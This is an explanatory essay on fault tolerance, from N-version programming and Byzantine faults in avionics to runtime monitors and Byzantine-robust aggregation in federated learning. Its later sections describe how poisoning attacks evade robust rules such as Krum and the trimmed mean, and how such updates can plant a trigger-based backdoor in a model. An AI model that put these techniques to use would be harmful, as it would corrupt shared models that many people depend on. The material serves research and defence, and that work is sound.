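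*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

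Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and on two tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 tests with joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence, though the evidence was far stronger than that, with the number of joint failures about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

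The shared mistakes came from how people think about the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two possible arrangements. Programmers with different backgrounds often made the same mistakes. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all affected programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

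Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines. They concluded only that voting may improve reliability by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Littlewood and Strigini similarly read the later experiments as showing that separately written versions are more reliable together than alone, but by much less than independence would imply.

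### A three-way vote, with and without independence

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason. Even a small share of such failures can cancel most of the benefit of voting.

Take three programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs, so *p* = 0.001. The vote fails if at least two of them do. If they fail independently, the probability is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 0.000003$$

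or about one run in 334,000.

Now suppose that one failure in ten is shared, so that all three programs fail together. Each program still fails once in 1,000 runs, but 0.0001 of its failure probability comes from the common cause and about 0.0009 from faults of its own. The vote fails whenever the common cause strikes, and also when two programs happen to fail separately:

$$0.0001 + 3 \times 0.0009^2 \approx 0.000102$$

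That is about one run in 9,800.

| Design | Share of failures in common | The system fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| One program | – | 1,000 runs |
| Three programs, majority vote | none | 334,000 runs |
| Three programs, majority vote | 1 in 100 | 77,000 runs |
| Three programs, majority vote | 1 in 10 | 9,800 runs |

When one failure in ten is shared, voting makes the system about ten times as reliable as a single program, compared with more than 300 times if the programs failed independently. Adding programs hardly helps. With nine, a majority would almost never fail independently on the same run, but the common cause would still make all nine fail once in 10,000 runs.

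Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no particular misconception. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the next program is more likely to fail too. Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program ever fails on them, while on the remaining 1% each program fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Each program again fails once in 1,000 runs overall. But on a hard input, at least two of the three programs fail with probability 0.028, so the vote fails about once in 3,600 runs. The vote therefore fails more often than in the previous example, although no two programs contain the same bug.

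A manufacturer could try to measure the shared failures in its own system and allow for them, but the testing would take too long. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together around once in several billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal a single joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the programs were independent. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore show that programs do not fail independently, but they cannot establish independence for very reliable programs.

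Cost used to limit the number of versions. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again. But the versions are still not independent, because language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

### Byzantine faults in aircraft and spacecraft

Independence is easier to defend for hardware. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume independence for computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies and enough shielding. A single Byzantine part can still defeat these precautions by making the healthy computers disagree.

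Many engineers doubted that this happened outside textbooks. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2004) thought the story about generals might have encouraged the belief that the problem was a myth. In *The real Byzantine Generals*, they set out to dispel that belief, and traced how such faults arise in electrical signals and spread through digital circuits. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) described a series of incidents in the control system of a major airliner type. According to a synopsis by RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University, the incidents almost led to the whole type being grounded.

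NASA's *Test Stories* describes a laboratory experiment that shows one physical cause of Byzantine faults. Researchers exposed a communication chip to heavy ions, which flipped bits in its registers and memory. The chip was designed for networks in which every computer transmits at set times. Over many thousands of runs, Byzantine faults caused several failures of the whole system. Most of these failures came from damage to the registers that keep time, which made the chip transmit at the edge of the permitted period. Because receivers' clocks always differ slightly, one healthy computer can accept such a message as on time while another rejects it as late, even though both follow the rules.

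A fault of this kind appeared in a Space Shuttle in May 2008, during preparations for mission STS-124. Driscoll later described how the Shuttle's four main computers, all working properly, began to disagree, first one against three and eventually all four with one another. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data. Majority voting among the computers could not help because the fault was in the data they received.

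A comparable failure occurred on a passenger flight in June 2020, when an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei lost all three of its primary flight control computers and stopped with ten metres of runway left. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common*, attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem. It was also a common-cause failure, since the three computers were meant to back one another up but stopped together.

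The known remedy is to have the computers exchange their sensor data and agree on it before acting. Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues report in *IGOR* that spacecraft and aircraft commonly do this, but that the exchange delays every action and makes control less precise.

### What certification asks for instead

Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system enters service, so regulators rely largely on evidence about how the system was built. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has industry versions such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Aviation software has its own standard, DO-178C. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes four *safety integrity levels*, with traffic lights at the lowest level and fly-by-wire flight control at the highest. Higher levels require more redundancy, stricter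 design rules and more rigorous testing.

Good practice probably makes failures rarer, but nobody has established by how much. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability they could claim for a system built using the practices for a given level. They also criticised DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that a system had achieved it, accepting what they considered insufficient evidence of a different kind. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the top level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

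Airliners nevertheless have an excellent record. The National Academies put the risk of death on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. Conventional aviation software has earned some trust through decades of service and small changes to designs that already worked, but a new kind of component has no such history.

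Machine learning also removes the written specification on which the standards depend. Reviewers can check each part of an ordinary program against its specification. The National Academies explain that a learned component's specification is in effect its set of training examples, which can never cover every situation. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses part of this problem. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system meets a situation beyond its abilities, as when a camera works perfectly but the program does not recognise what is in the image.

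The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance with extra objectives for learned components. Developers have to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the component performs well on data not used in training. The 2024 edition covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. These objectives make the evidence more systematic, but they do not reduce the three billion hours of testing needed.

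### A simple monitor beside a complex component

Engineers can avoid trusting a complex component by letting a simpler one overrule it. Some early systems with two programs worked this way. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls on the Airbus A310, which disconnected if the outputs of two programs differed by more than a set amount. The crew could then land by other means. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Two programs are too few to outvote a wrong answer, but comparing them is enough to detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state, if the system has one. The comparison misses a failure when both programs give the same wrong answer.

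A more general design, known as the *simplex architecture* or *run-time assurance*, has three parts. A complex controller runs the system in normal operation. A simple backup controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor continually checks whether the backup could keep the system safe if it took over now, and switches to the backup before that stops being true.

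A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must trigger braking when a stationary obstacle is 50 metres ahead. The complex controller may be a neural network that nobody understands, but as long as the monitor brakes in time, the car will not hit the obstacle, whatever the network does. The design in effect treats the network as a Byzantine participant, and the proof covers only the monitor and the backup.

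This guarantee holds only if the road is dry enough for the assumed braking, the monitor and backup do not fail together with the complex controller, and a safe action exists. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Above all, the monitor needs accurate information about where the obstacle is. If it gets its distance from the obstacle from the same learned vision system as the controller, and that system fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will calculate the stopping distance correctly but still let the car keep driving.

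The design is therefore much more convincing for a learned controller than for learned perception. An engineer can write a formula for stopping distance, but nobody has one for "there is a pedestrian in this image". The National Academies compare an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a safety target of one error in a billion, and conclude that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is measured per image and aviation targets are usually set per hour, and many misread images do no harm. But even a classifier that was right 99.9% of the time would err a million times as often as the target allows. For the 97% classifier to meet the target, a monitor could miss no more than one in 30 million of the classifier's errors.

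Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose a monitor for components that have no formal specification:

1. Engineers record how the network represents many inputs internally, and whether each decision was right.
2. They group similar cases and draw a box around each group, marking it as good or bad.
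3. In operation, the monitor accepts a decision if the new input falls in a good box and rejects it if the input falls in a bad one.
4. After a rejection, the system can switch to a simpler controller.

The resulting guarantee is statistical. It has the form

$$P(\text{error rate} \le \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

which means that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the component errs on no more than a fraction ε of inputs. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than a proof that errors never occur, which they consider infeasible in an unpredictable environment. They give one bound for errors inside a box and another for how often future inputs will fall within the boxes, and leave the exact way of combining the two to future work. They also note that a monitor which rejects every input is perfectly safe and perfectly useless, so its designer has to trade safety against performance.

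The testing limit also applies to a monitored component. If it makes no errors on *m* representative inputs, the smallest ε supported with 95% confidence is about 3/*m*. A million error-free inputs therefore support a bound of three in a million, and a bound of one in a billion would take three billion. A monitor can greatly lower the error rate, but confirming the lower rate by counting errors takes as much evidence as it would without the monitor. Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of the counting, but methods for verifying neural networks do not yet scale to the large models used for perception.

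The statistics also assume that future inputs resemble the recorded ones. Designers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar conditions, but the National Academies warn that such a detector also makes mistakes if it relies on machine learning. A network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as something familiar, and the detector will not flag it. The classifier and its detector are then likely to fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

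A different type of sensor weakens this link. Radar can measure the distance to an obstacle that a camera-based system does not recognise, so a monitor that uses radar need not share that system's mistakes. The monitor still has to work in conditions its designers did not foresee. Engineers can test a detector on unfamiliar examples kept out of its training, but the result is valid only if those examples represent the ones it will encounter in use. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this beforehand.

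## From 2017: learning rules that resist false gradients, and the attacks that beat them

Majority voting works for flight computers because their correct outputs match, or nearly match. Honest gradients differ because they are computed from different samples of data. The server therefore has no majority value to pick and must instead estimate the average of the honest gradients.

From 2017, researchers proposed many aggregation rules for this task and proved guarantees for them. Within two years, others found attacks that did serious damage without contradicting the proofs.

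### Why one participant can control the average

Averaging gives no protection at all. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule that multiplies each vector by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results:

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n$$

Suppose that participant *n* is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector *U*. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \lambda_1 V_1 - \dots - \lambda_{n-1} V_{n-1}\right)$$

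Putting this into the first formula cancels the honest terms and leaves *F* = *U*. For example, if four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, their total is 4.2. A fifth that wants the average to be −10 needs a total of −50, so it sends −54.2. Giving the fifth participant a smaller weight doesn't help, because it can send a proportionally larger number. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server doesn't know which participant should get that weight.

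The Byzantine participant must know what the others send to hit an exact target, but it can do a lot of damage without knowing. If it sends −50, the average of the five values is −9.16, while the honest average is 1.05. The server then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, by nearly nine times the correct distance.

### Five rules that limit the damage

Most of the proposed defences are variants or combinations of a few rules:

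- The *coordinate-wise median* treats each position in the vectors separately and takes the median of the *n* numbers there.
- The *trimmed mean* also works position by position. It discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers and averages the other *n* − 2*f*.
- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median.
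- *Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire, returns one of the vectors it received. It gives each vector a score, the sum of the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, and returns the vector with the lowest score. It needs *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2.
- *MultiKrum* averages the *m* vectors with the lowest scores.

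With the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50, and *f* = 1, Krum scores each value by adding its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 each score 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The values 0.9 and 1.2 each score 0.05, and −50 scores about 5,192. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the participant with the lowest number, so if the participants are numbered in this order, Krum returns 1.0.

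The table gives the results for this case and for a subtler one, in which the Byzantine participant sends 0.85. The correct answer in both is the honest average, 1.05.

| Rule | False value of −50 | False value of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −9.16 | 1.01 |
| Median (coordinate-wise or geometric) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| MultiKrum, *m* = 4 | 1.05 | 0.96 |

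All the robust rules easily withstand the crude lie. The small lie reverses the ranking, and plain averaging comes closest because the false value makes up only a fifth of the average. The same false value makes Krum choose a value near the low end of the honest ones, and it makes MultiKrum discard the honest 1.2, which is now the most isolated value.

Krum ignores each vector's most distant neighbours because a simpler rule fails against collusion. Suppose the server chose the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to *all* the others. One Byzantine participant could send −50 and a second could send −9.16, the average of the other five values. The server would choose −9.16, because the average of a set has the smallest sum of squared distances to its members. The server never chooses −50, but that value moves the average to the one the second participant sends.

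The server could instead search for the most tightly packed group of *n* − *f* vectors, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of participants. Krum compares only pairs of vectors, so its computation grows with the square of the number of participants.

### The unavoidable loss of accuracy

A rule that always returned zero would resist every attack and learn nothing, so robustness alone is not enough. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how accurate a robust method can be. They assume that every participant has *k* data points from the same source, and that a fraction α = *f*/*n* of the participants is Byzantine. For losses shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, they show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

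$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

The second term is the ordinary error from having only *nk* data points. The first is the error added by the Byzantine participants. A false vector can go undetected if its error is similar to that of the honest vectors, which is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, and a fraction α of such vectors shifts the result by about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$.

The two terms are equal when *f* is the square root of *n*. Ignoring constants, up to about ten Byzantine participants out of 100 add less error than the limited data does. Recruiting more participants reduces only the second term if the Byzantine share stays the same. Giving each participant more data reduces both terms.

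Yin and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median does too, apart from an extra error of about 1/*k*, which is unimportant when each participant has at least as many data points as there are participants. The trimmed mean must be given an upper limit on the number of Byzantine participants, and it loses accuracy if that limit is much too high. It also needs extreme gradient values to be rarer than the median needs them to be.

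They tested both rules by dividing 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and making two of them Byzantine. These two computed their gradients correctly but from false labels, with every 0 marked as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. None of the gradients they sent was extreme. Without the false labels, a simple classifier was right on 88.0% of test images. With them, it was right on 76.8% when the server averaged the gradients, 87.2% when it used the median, and 86.9% when it used the trimmed mean. This was a fairly mild test, because the Byzantine machines did not adapt to the defence.

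### The robustness coefficient

Error rates like these depend on assumptions about the data. The *robustness coefficient*, written κ, describes the aggregation rule alone. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the idea, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, sharpened it into a single number for each rule:

$$\kappa(F) = \max \frac{\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

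Here *S* is a group of *n* − *f* vectors that could be the honest ones, and $\bar{x}_S$ is their average. The numerator is the rule's squared error, and the denominator is the variance of the honest vectors. The maximum (strictly a supremum, which the fraction may approach without reaching) is over all possible vectors and all choices of *S*. In the example with a false value of 0.85, the honest variance is 0.0125 and Krum's squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225. The ratio is 1.8, so Krum's coefficient for five participants is at least 1.8.

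No rule can have a coefficient below

$$\frac{f}{n - 2f}$$

Allouah and colleagues prove this with another pair of indistinguishable worlds. In both, eight of ten participants send 0 and two send 1, and up to two of the ten may be Byzantine.

1. If the eight zeros are the honest values, the honest variance is zero. A rule with a finite coefficient must then make no error, so it has to return 0.
2. If two of the zeros are false, the honest values are six zeros and two ones. Their average is 0.25 and their variance 0.1875. The rule still returns 0, because it receives the same numbers, so its squared error is 0.0625.

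The ratio in the second case is 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3, which is also 2/(10 − 4). The bound grows without limit as *f* approaches *n*/2.

The coefficient κ limits how well a model can be trained. A perfectly trained model would have an honest gradient of zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds of gradient descent, the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κ*G*², where *G*² measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ. They also show that mixing each vector with its neighbours before aggregation can bring a weak rule close to the best possible coefficient. This matters most when participants hold different data.

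Blanchard and colleagues proposed MultiKrum in 2017, and many practitioners preferred it to Krum, but no one had proved any guarantee for it until Bareilles and colleagues did so in February 2026. Their proof uses a score that counts one more neighbour than the original score. A vector with a low score is close to its nearest neighbours, at least *n* − 2*f* of which must be honest, so it cannot be far from the honest average. MultiKrum always has low-scoring vectors to choose from, because the honest vectors are among the candidates and their average score is at most twice the honest variance. These two facts bound the coefficient for every *m* up to *n* − *f*. The bound falls when *m* is large, because at most *f* of the *m* vectors in the average are false.

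The table applies the results of the two papers to 100 participants, ten of them Byzantine.

| Rule | The coefficient is at least | The coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum, *m* = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 5.06 |
| Geometric median | 1.00 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |

In this setting, the trimmed mean has a better worst case than Krum or either median, because the upper limit on its error is below the lower limits on theirs. It is still unknown whether it also beats MultiKrum, because their ranges overlap. Krum and the medians do poorly because they can return a value from one side of a divided group. If 45 honest participants send −1 and 45 send 1, ten Byzantine participants sending 1 can make all three rules return 1, although the honest average is 0.

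### A harmful vector at an ordinary distance

A model may have billions of parameters, and with so many dimensions, the distance between gradients is a poor guide to the harm they can do. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that a method can converge as guaranteed, meaning that training settles down, and still produce a useless model.

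Suppose a gradient has a million entries, and the honest values in each entry vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The small differences add up across the entries, so an honest vector is typically about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$ = 1,000 from the honest average, and two honest vectors are typically about 1,414 apart.

A Byzantine participant sends the honest average with 500 added to one entry. Its distance from a typical honest vector is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 + 500^2}$, or about 1,118. The false vector is closer to every honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another, so Krum will choose it. One parameter then receives an update that is wrong by 500 standard deviations. The largest error that can get through this way grows with the square root of the number of parameters, because honest vectors are further apart when they have more entries.

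A rule that works position by position would discard the 500. El Mhamdi and colleagues combined the two approaches in a rule called *Bulyan*. It applies Krum or a similar rule repeatedly until it has chosen *n* − 2*f* vectors. Then, in each position, it averages the *n* − 4*f* numbers nearest the median. Bulyan needs at least 4*f* + 3 participants, so slightly less than a quarter of them can be Byzantine. It can also discard a lot of honest work. With 51 participants and *f* = 12, it keeps 27 vectors and then averages only three numbers in each position.

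When a rule handles each position in the gradient separately, small errors in many positions can add up to a large one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules when the honest gradients have limited variance in every direction but may include occasional extreme values. Under these conditions, the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean is larger than the best achievable error by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, that factor is more than 30,000.

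In a more drastic approach, each participant sends only the sign of each gradient entry, and the server takes a majority vote on whether each parameter should go up or down. This limits each participant to one vote per parameter. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) works out how many Byzantine participants this method tolerates, but lists very high dimension as an unsolved problem for both the method and the field.

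### Small shifts inside the honest spread

Most early defences assumed that an attacker has to send unusual values. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters work better. The attack places the false values just close enough to the honest average that some honest values lie further from it.

Suppose 24 of 50 participants are Byzantine and all send the same number, somewhat above the honest average. If two honest participants send even higher numbers, 26 of the 50 values are at or above the false one, and it becomes the median. If the 26 honest values are normally distributed, about two of them should be more than 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The formula of Baruch and colleagues gives a more optimistic 1.75 because it uses all 50 participants instead of the 26 honest ones. The attacker repeats this for every parameter.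 It can estimate the average and the spread from the data of the machines it controls, so it does not need to see the honest participants' data.

The attack was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that reached 59.6% accuracy when not attacked. A fifth of the participants then shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% of its original value under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, losing 28%. When only one participant in 20 was Byzantine, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third.

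The reason is the same as in the example with 0.85. If a fifth of the participants shift their vectors by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum may select a false vector and so take on the full shift. But averaging is still no defence, because the attacker could make one of its machines send an enormous vector instead.

A small shift does so much harm because it is the same in every round. Honest errors point in different directions and largely cancel over time, but the false shifts accumulate, so the parameters drift until the honest gradient is large enough to offset the shift. The model then stops improving while it is still visibly wrong.

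The same method can plant a backdoor. Baruch and colleagues trained the false updates to make the model assign any image with a bright square in its corner to one chosen category, while keeping every parameter within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, more than 80% of marked images went to that category under each of the three robust rules, compared with 7% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. On the simpler digit images, the backdoor worked almost every time and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point, so a server that measures only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. With larger shifts, the backdoor on digit images worked every time even under averaging.

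### A small error in the wrong direction

Most guarantees limit the distance between the server's result and the honest average. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out that gradient descent depends on direction. If the result points away from the true gradient, even slightly, the step increases the loss.

Their example has three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two Byzantine participants send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way. The trimmed mean with *f* = 2 also gives −0.1 because it keeps only the middle value.

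The answer has the wrong sign because the honest values vary by more than their average differs from zero. It is still a value that an honest participant sent, and a good result as measured by the robustness coefficient. The squared error is 0.04 and the honest variance is about 0.027, a ratio of 1.5. With two Byzantine participants out of five, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.

This situation is bound to arise as training succeeds. The true gradient shrinks towards zero near the best parameters, but the random differences between honest participants remain. Suppose that 12 of 25 participants are Byzantine and send very low values. The median is then the lowest of the 13 honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the honest average. Once an entry of the true gradient is smaller than that, the attack can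 usually reverse its sign.

Beating Krum requires the opposite tactic. The Byzantine participants all send the same short vector, pointing slightly away from the honest average. Identical vectors are at distance zero from one another, so their scores are very low. When *n* = 2*f* + 3, the smallest number Krum allows, each false vector has *f* − 1 identical copies among its *f* + 1 nearest neighbours, so only two distances add to its score. An honest vector has no identical copies, so all *f* + 1 distances add to its score. With enough participants, Krum chooses the false vector. Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with 25 participants and started the attacks after 100 passes through the data. The median failed with 12 Byzantine participants, and Krum failed with 11.

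None of this contradicts the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues. They did require Krum's result to point, on average, in roughly the right direction, but they proved this only for cases where the noise in honest gradients is small compared with the gradient. For 50 participants, ten of them Byzantine, the noise must be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length. If the noise in each honest gradient is as large as the gradient itself, every participant would need about 400 times as much data per round to meet this condition, and still more later in training, as the gradient shrinks.

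### Why a rule needs memory

The rules described so far use only the vectors from the current round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) argued in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that these rules fail because they ignore earlier rounds, however well they combine the current vectors.

Suppose that 100 participants each compute a gradient from one randomly chosen example, and up to ten of them may be Byzantine. There are two possible worlds:

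1. Everyone is honest. One example in 20 gives a gradient of 20 and the others give 0, so the true gradient is 1.
2. Every honest gradient is 0, and so is the true gradient. In each round, some of the ten Byzantine participants send 20. They vary how many do so to match the first world, where about five values per round are 20.

The numbers in the two worlds can match exactly in about 99 rounds out of 100. In the remaining round, the first world produces more than ten values of 20, which ten liars cannot imitate. A rule that looks only at the current numbers, and not at who sent them, must therefore behave almost identically in both worlds. If it discards the 20s as outliers, it is wrong by 1 in the first world, and if it includes them, it is wrong by 1 in the second. Any compromise is wrong by about 0.5 or more in at least one world. Training for longer does not help, because the error is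 the same in every round.

The difference becomes obvious when the server compares several rounds, because everyone occasionally sends a 20 in the first world, while the same ten participants send all of them in the second.

*Momentum* gives the system this memory without requiring the server to keep a record of each participant. Every honest participant sends a running average of its gradients, $m_t$, instead of the latest gradient, $g_t$:

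$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, g_t$$

β is a number slightly below 1 that sets how slowly old gradients fade. With β = 0.99, every participant's running average in the first world settles near 1, typically within about 0.3. In the second world, the 90 honest participants all send 0. The median is now roughly right in both worlds, because honest participants no longer send values near 20.

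Momentum also weakens the attack of Baruch and colleagues, which hides false vectors within the spread of the honest ones. If the noise is independent from round to round, β = 0.9 reduces that spread to about 23% of its former size, and β = 0.99 to about 7%. A false vector that has to stay within the spread can then do correspondingly less harm. However, the running average includes gradients from earlier rounds, when the parameters were different. With a β very close to 1, participants agree more closely, but on a direction that may be out of date.

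Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a rule called *centred clipping*. The server starts from a guess *v*, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far any one vector can pull it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (V_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert V_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

The rule keeps differences shorter than τ as they are and shortens longer ones to τ. With the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50, a guess of 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the five differences become −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.5. Their average is −0.06, so the result is 0.94. The result would be the same if the false value were −50 million. No participant can pull the result further than τ/*n*, and unlike Krum, the rule uses input from every participant.

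In experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, the combination did better than every rule they compared it with, across several attacks. Accuracy changed little as they varied the clipping limit from 0.1 to 1,000. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* objects that their proof requires the server to know the variance of the honest gradients, and covers only cases where fewer than about one participant in ten is Byzantine.

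That paper proves that momentum also works with the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and a version of Krum, as long as fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine and all honest participants sample from the same data. The proof relies on the honest participants' running averages drawing closer together during training, which makes a rule more accurate if its error is proportional to their spread. In tests with four attacks on three image datasets, combining robust aggregation with momentum worked best, and either one alone did poorly against some of the attacks.

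Momentum averages out only the differences that change from round to round. If one hospital's patients always differ from another's, the two hospitals' running averages of their gradients will stay apart however long the memory is.

### Do real attackers control enough participants?

The attacks in these papers use between 5% and 48% of the participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) questioned whether an attacker could control so many in a working federated system. They assumed that the attacker controls only a tiny share of the participants and aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, and found that poisoning did little harm when the server used simple, low-overhead defences.

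The arithmetic supports them for large systems of phones. Suppose ten million phones take part and the server picks 1,000 at random in each round. An attacker would need two million phones to make up a fifth of each round, as in the CIFAR-10 test of Baruch and colleagues. An attacker with 10,000 phones, already a large operation, would average one phone per round and have five or more in only about one round in 270. If the server also limits the length of each update, a single participant can shift the average by no more than a thousandth of that limit. Plain averaging without such a limit would still be unsafe, since one enormous update can ruin a round.

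The conclusion depends on the number of participants, though. If 20 hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 5% of the total. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the same share of bad machines cut accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, even though those machines only had wrong labels.

It also assumes that faults occur independently across participants. A bug in one popular model of phone could corrupt the updates from every phone of that model. If the model had 15% of the market, the bug could affect about 15% of participants without anyone breaking into a device. It would probably be less precisely targeted than a deliberate attack, but it would be a common-cause failure far larger than a limit of 0.1% allows for.

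Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for some attacks. A backdoor is meant to leave it unchanged, so a small drop in accuracy after poisoning is weak evidence that the attacker hasn't planted one. In safety-critical use, even a loss of half a percentage point could matter if all the new errors fell on one group of patients.

Later attacks drop the assumption that every Byzantine participant is a hijacked real device. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) accept that compromising a large share of genuine devices is unrealistic, so their attacker registers fake participants instead. The fake participants push the shared model towards an inaccurate model chosen by the attacker, and the attack did substantial harm even when the server limited the length of updates. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) also uses fake participants, and argues that many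 earlier attacks were weak because their false updates partly cancelled out between rounds. Its fake participants push in the same direction every round, and they overcame several leading defences without knowledge of the honest updates.

Whether this is realistic depends mostly on how easy it is to join. An attacker would need about 1.1 million fake phones to make up 10% of a system with ten million real ones. In a system with 10,000 real participants, the attacker would need only about 1,100 fake ones, which one person may be able to run on rented computers. An operator can make this much harder by admitting only devices that prove they are genuine, or by requiring each participant to have a verified identity. If anyone can join anonymously, the operator has no good reason to assume that *f* is small.

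## From 2020: what is lost when honest participants hold different data

Suppose ten hospitals train a shared model to read scans, and only one treats patients with a certain rare disease. One parameter sets how strongly a particular shadow on the scan points to that disease. Nine hospitals have no cases to learn from, so they send 0 for this parameter, while the tenth sends 10. If all ten are honest, the average is 1, and over many rounds the model would learn to recognise the disease, but if the tenth hospital is Byzantine, the right value is 0.

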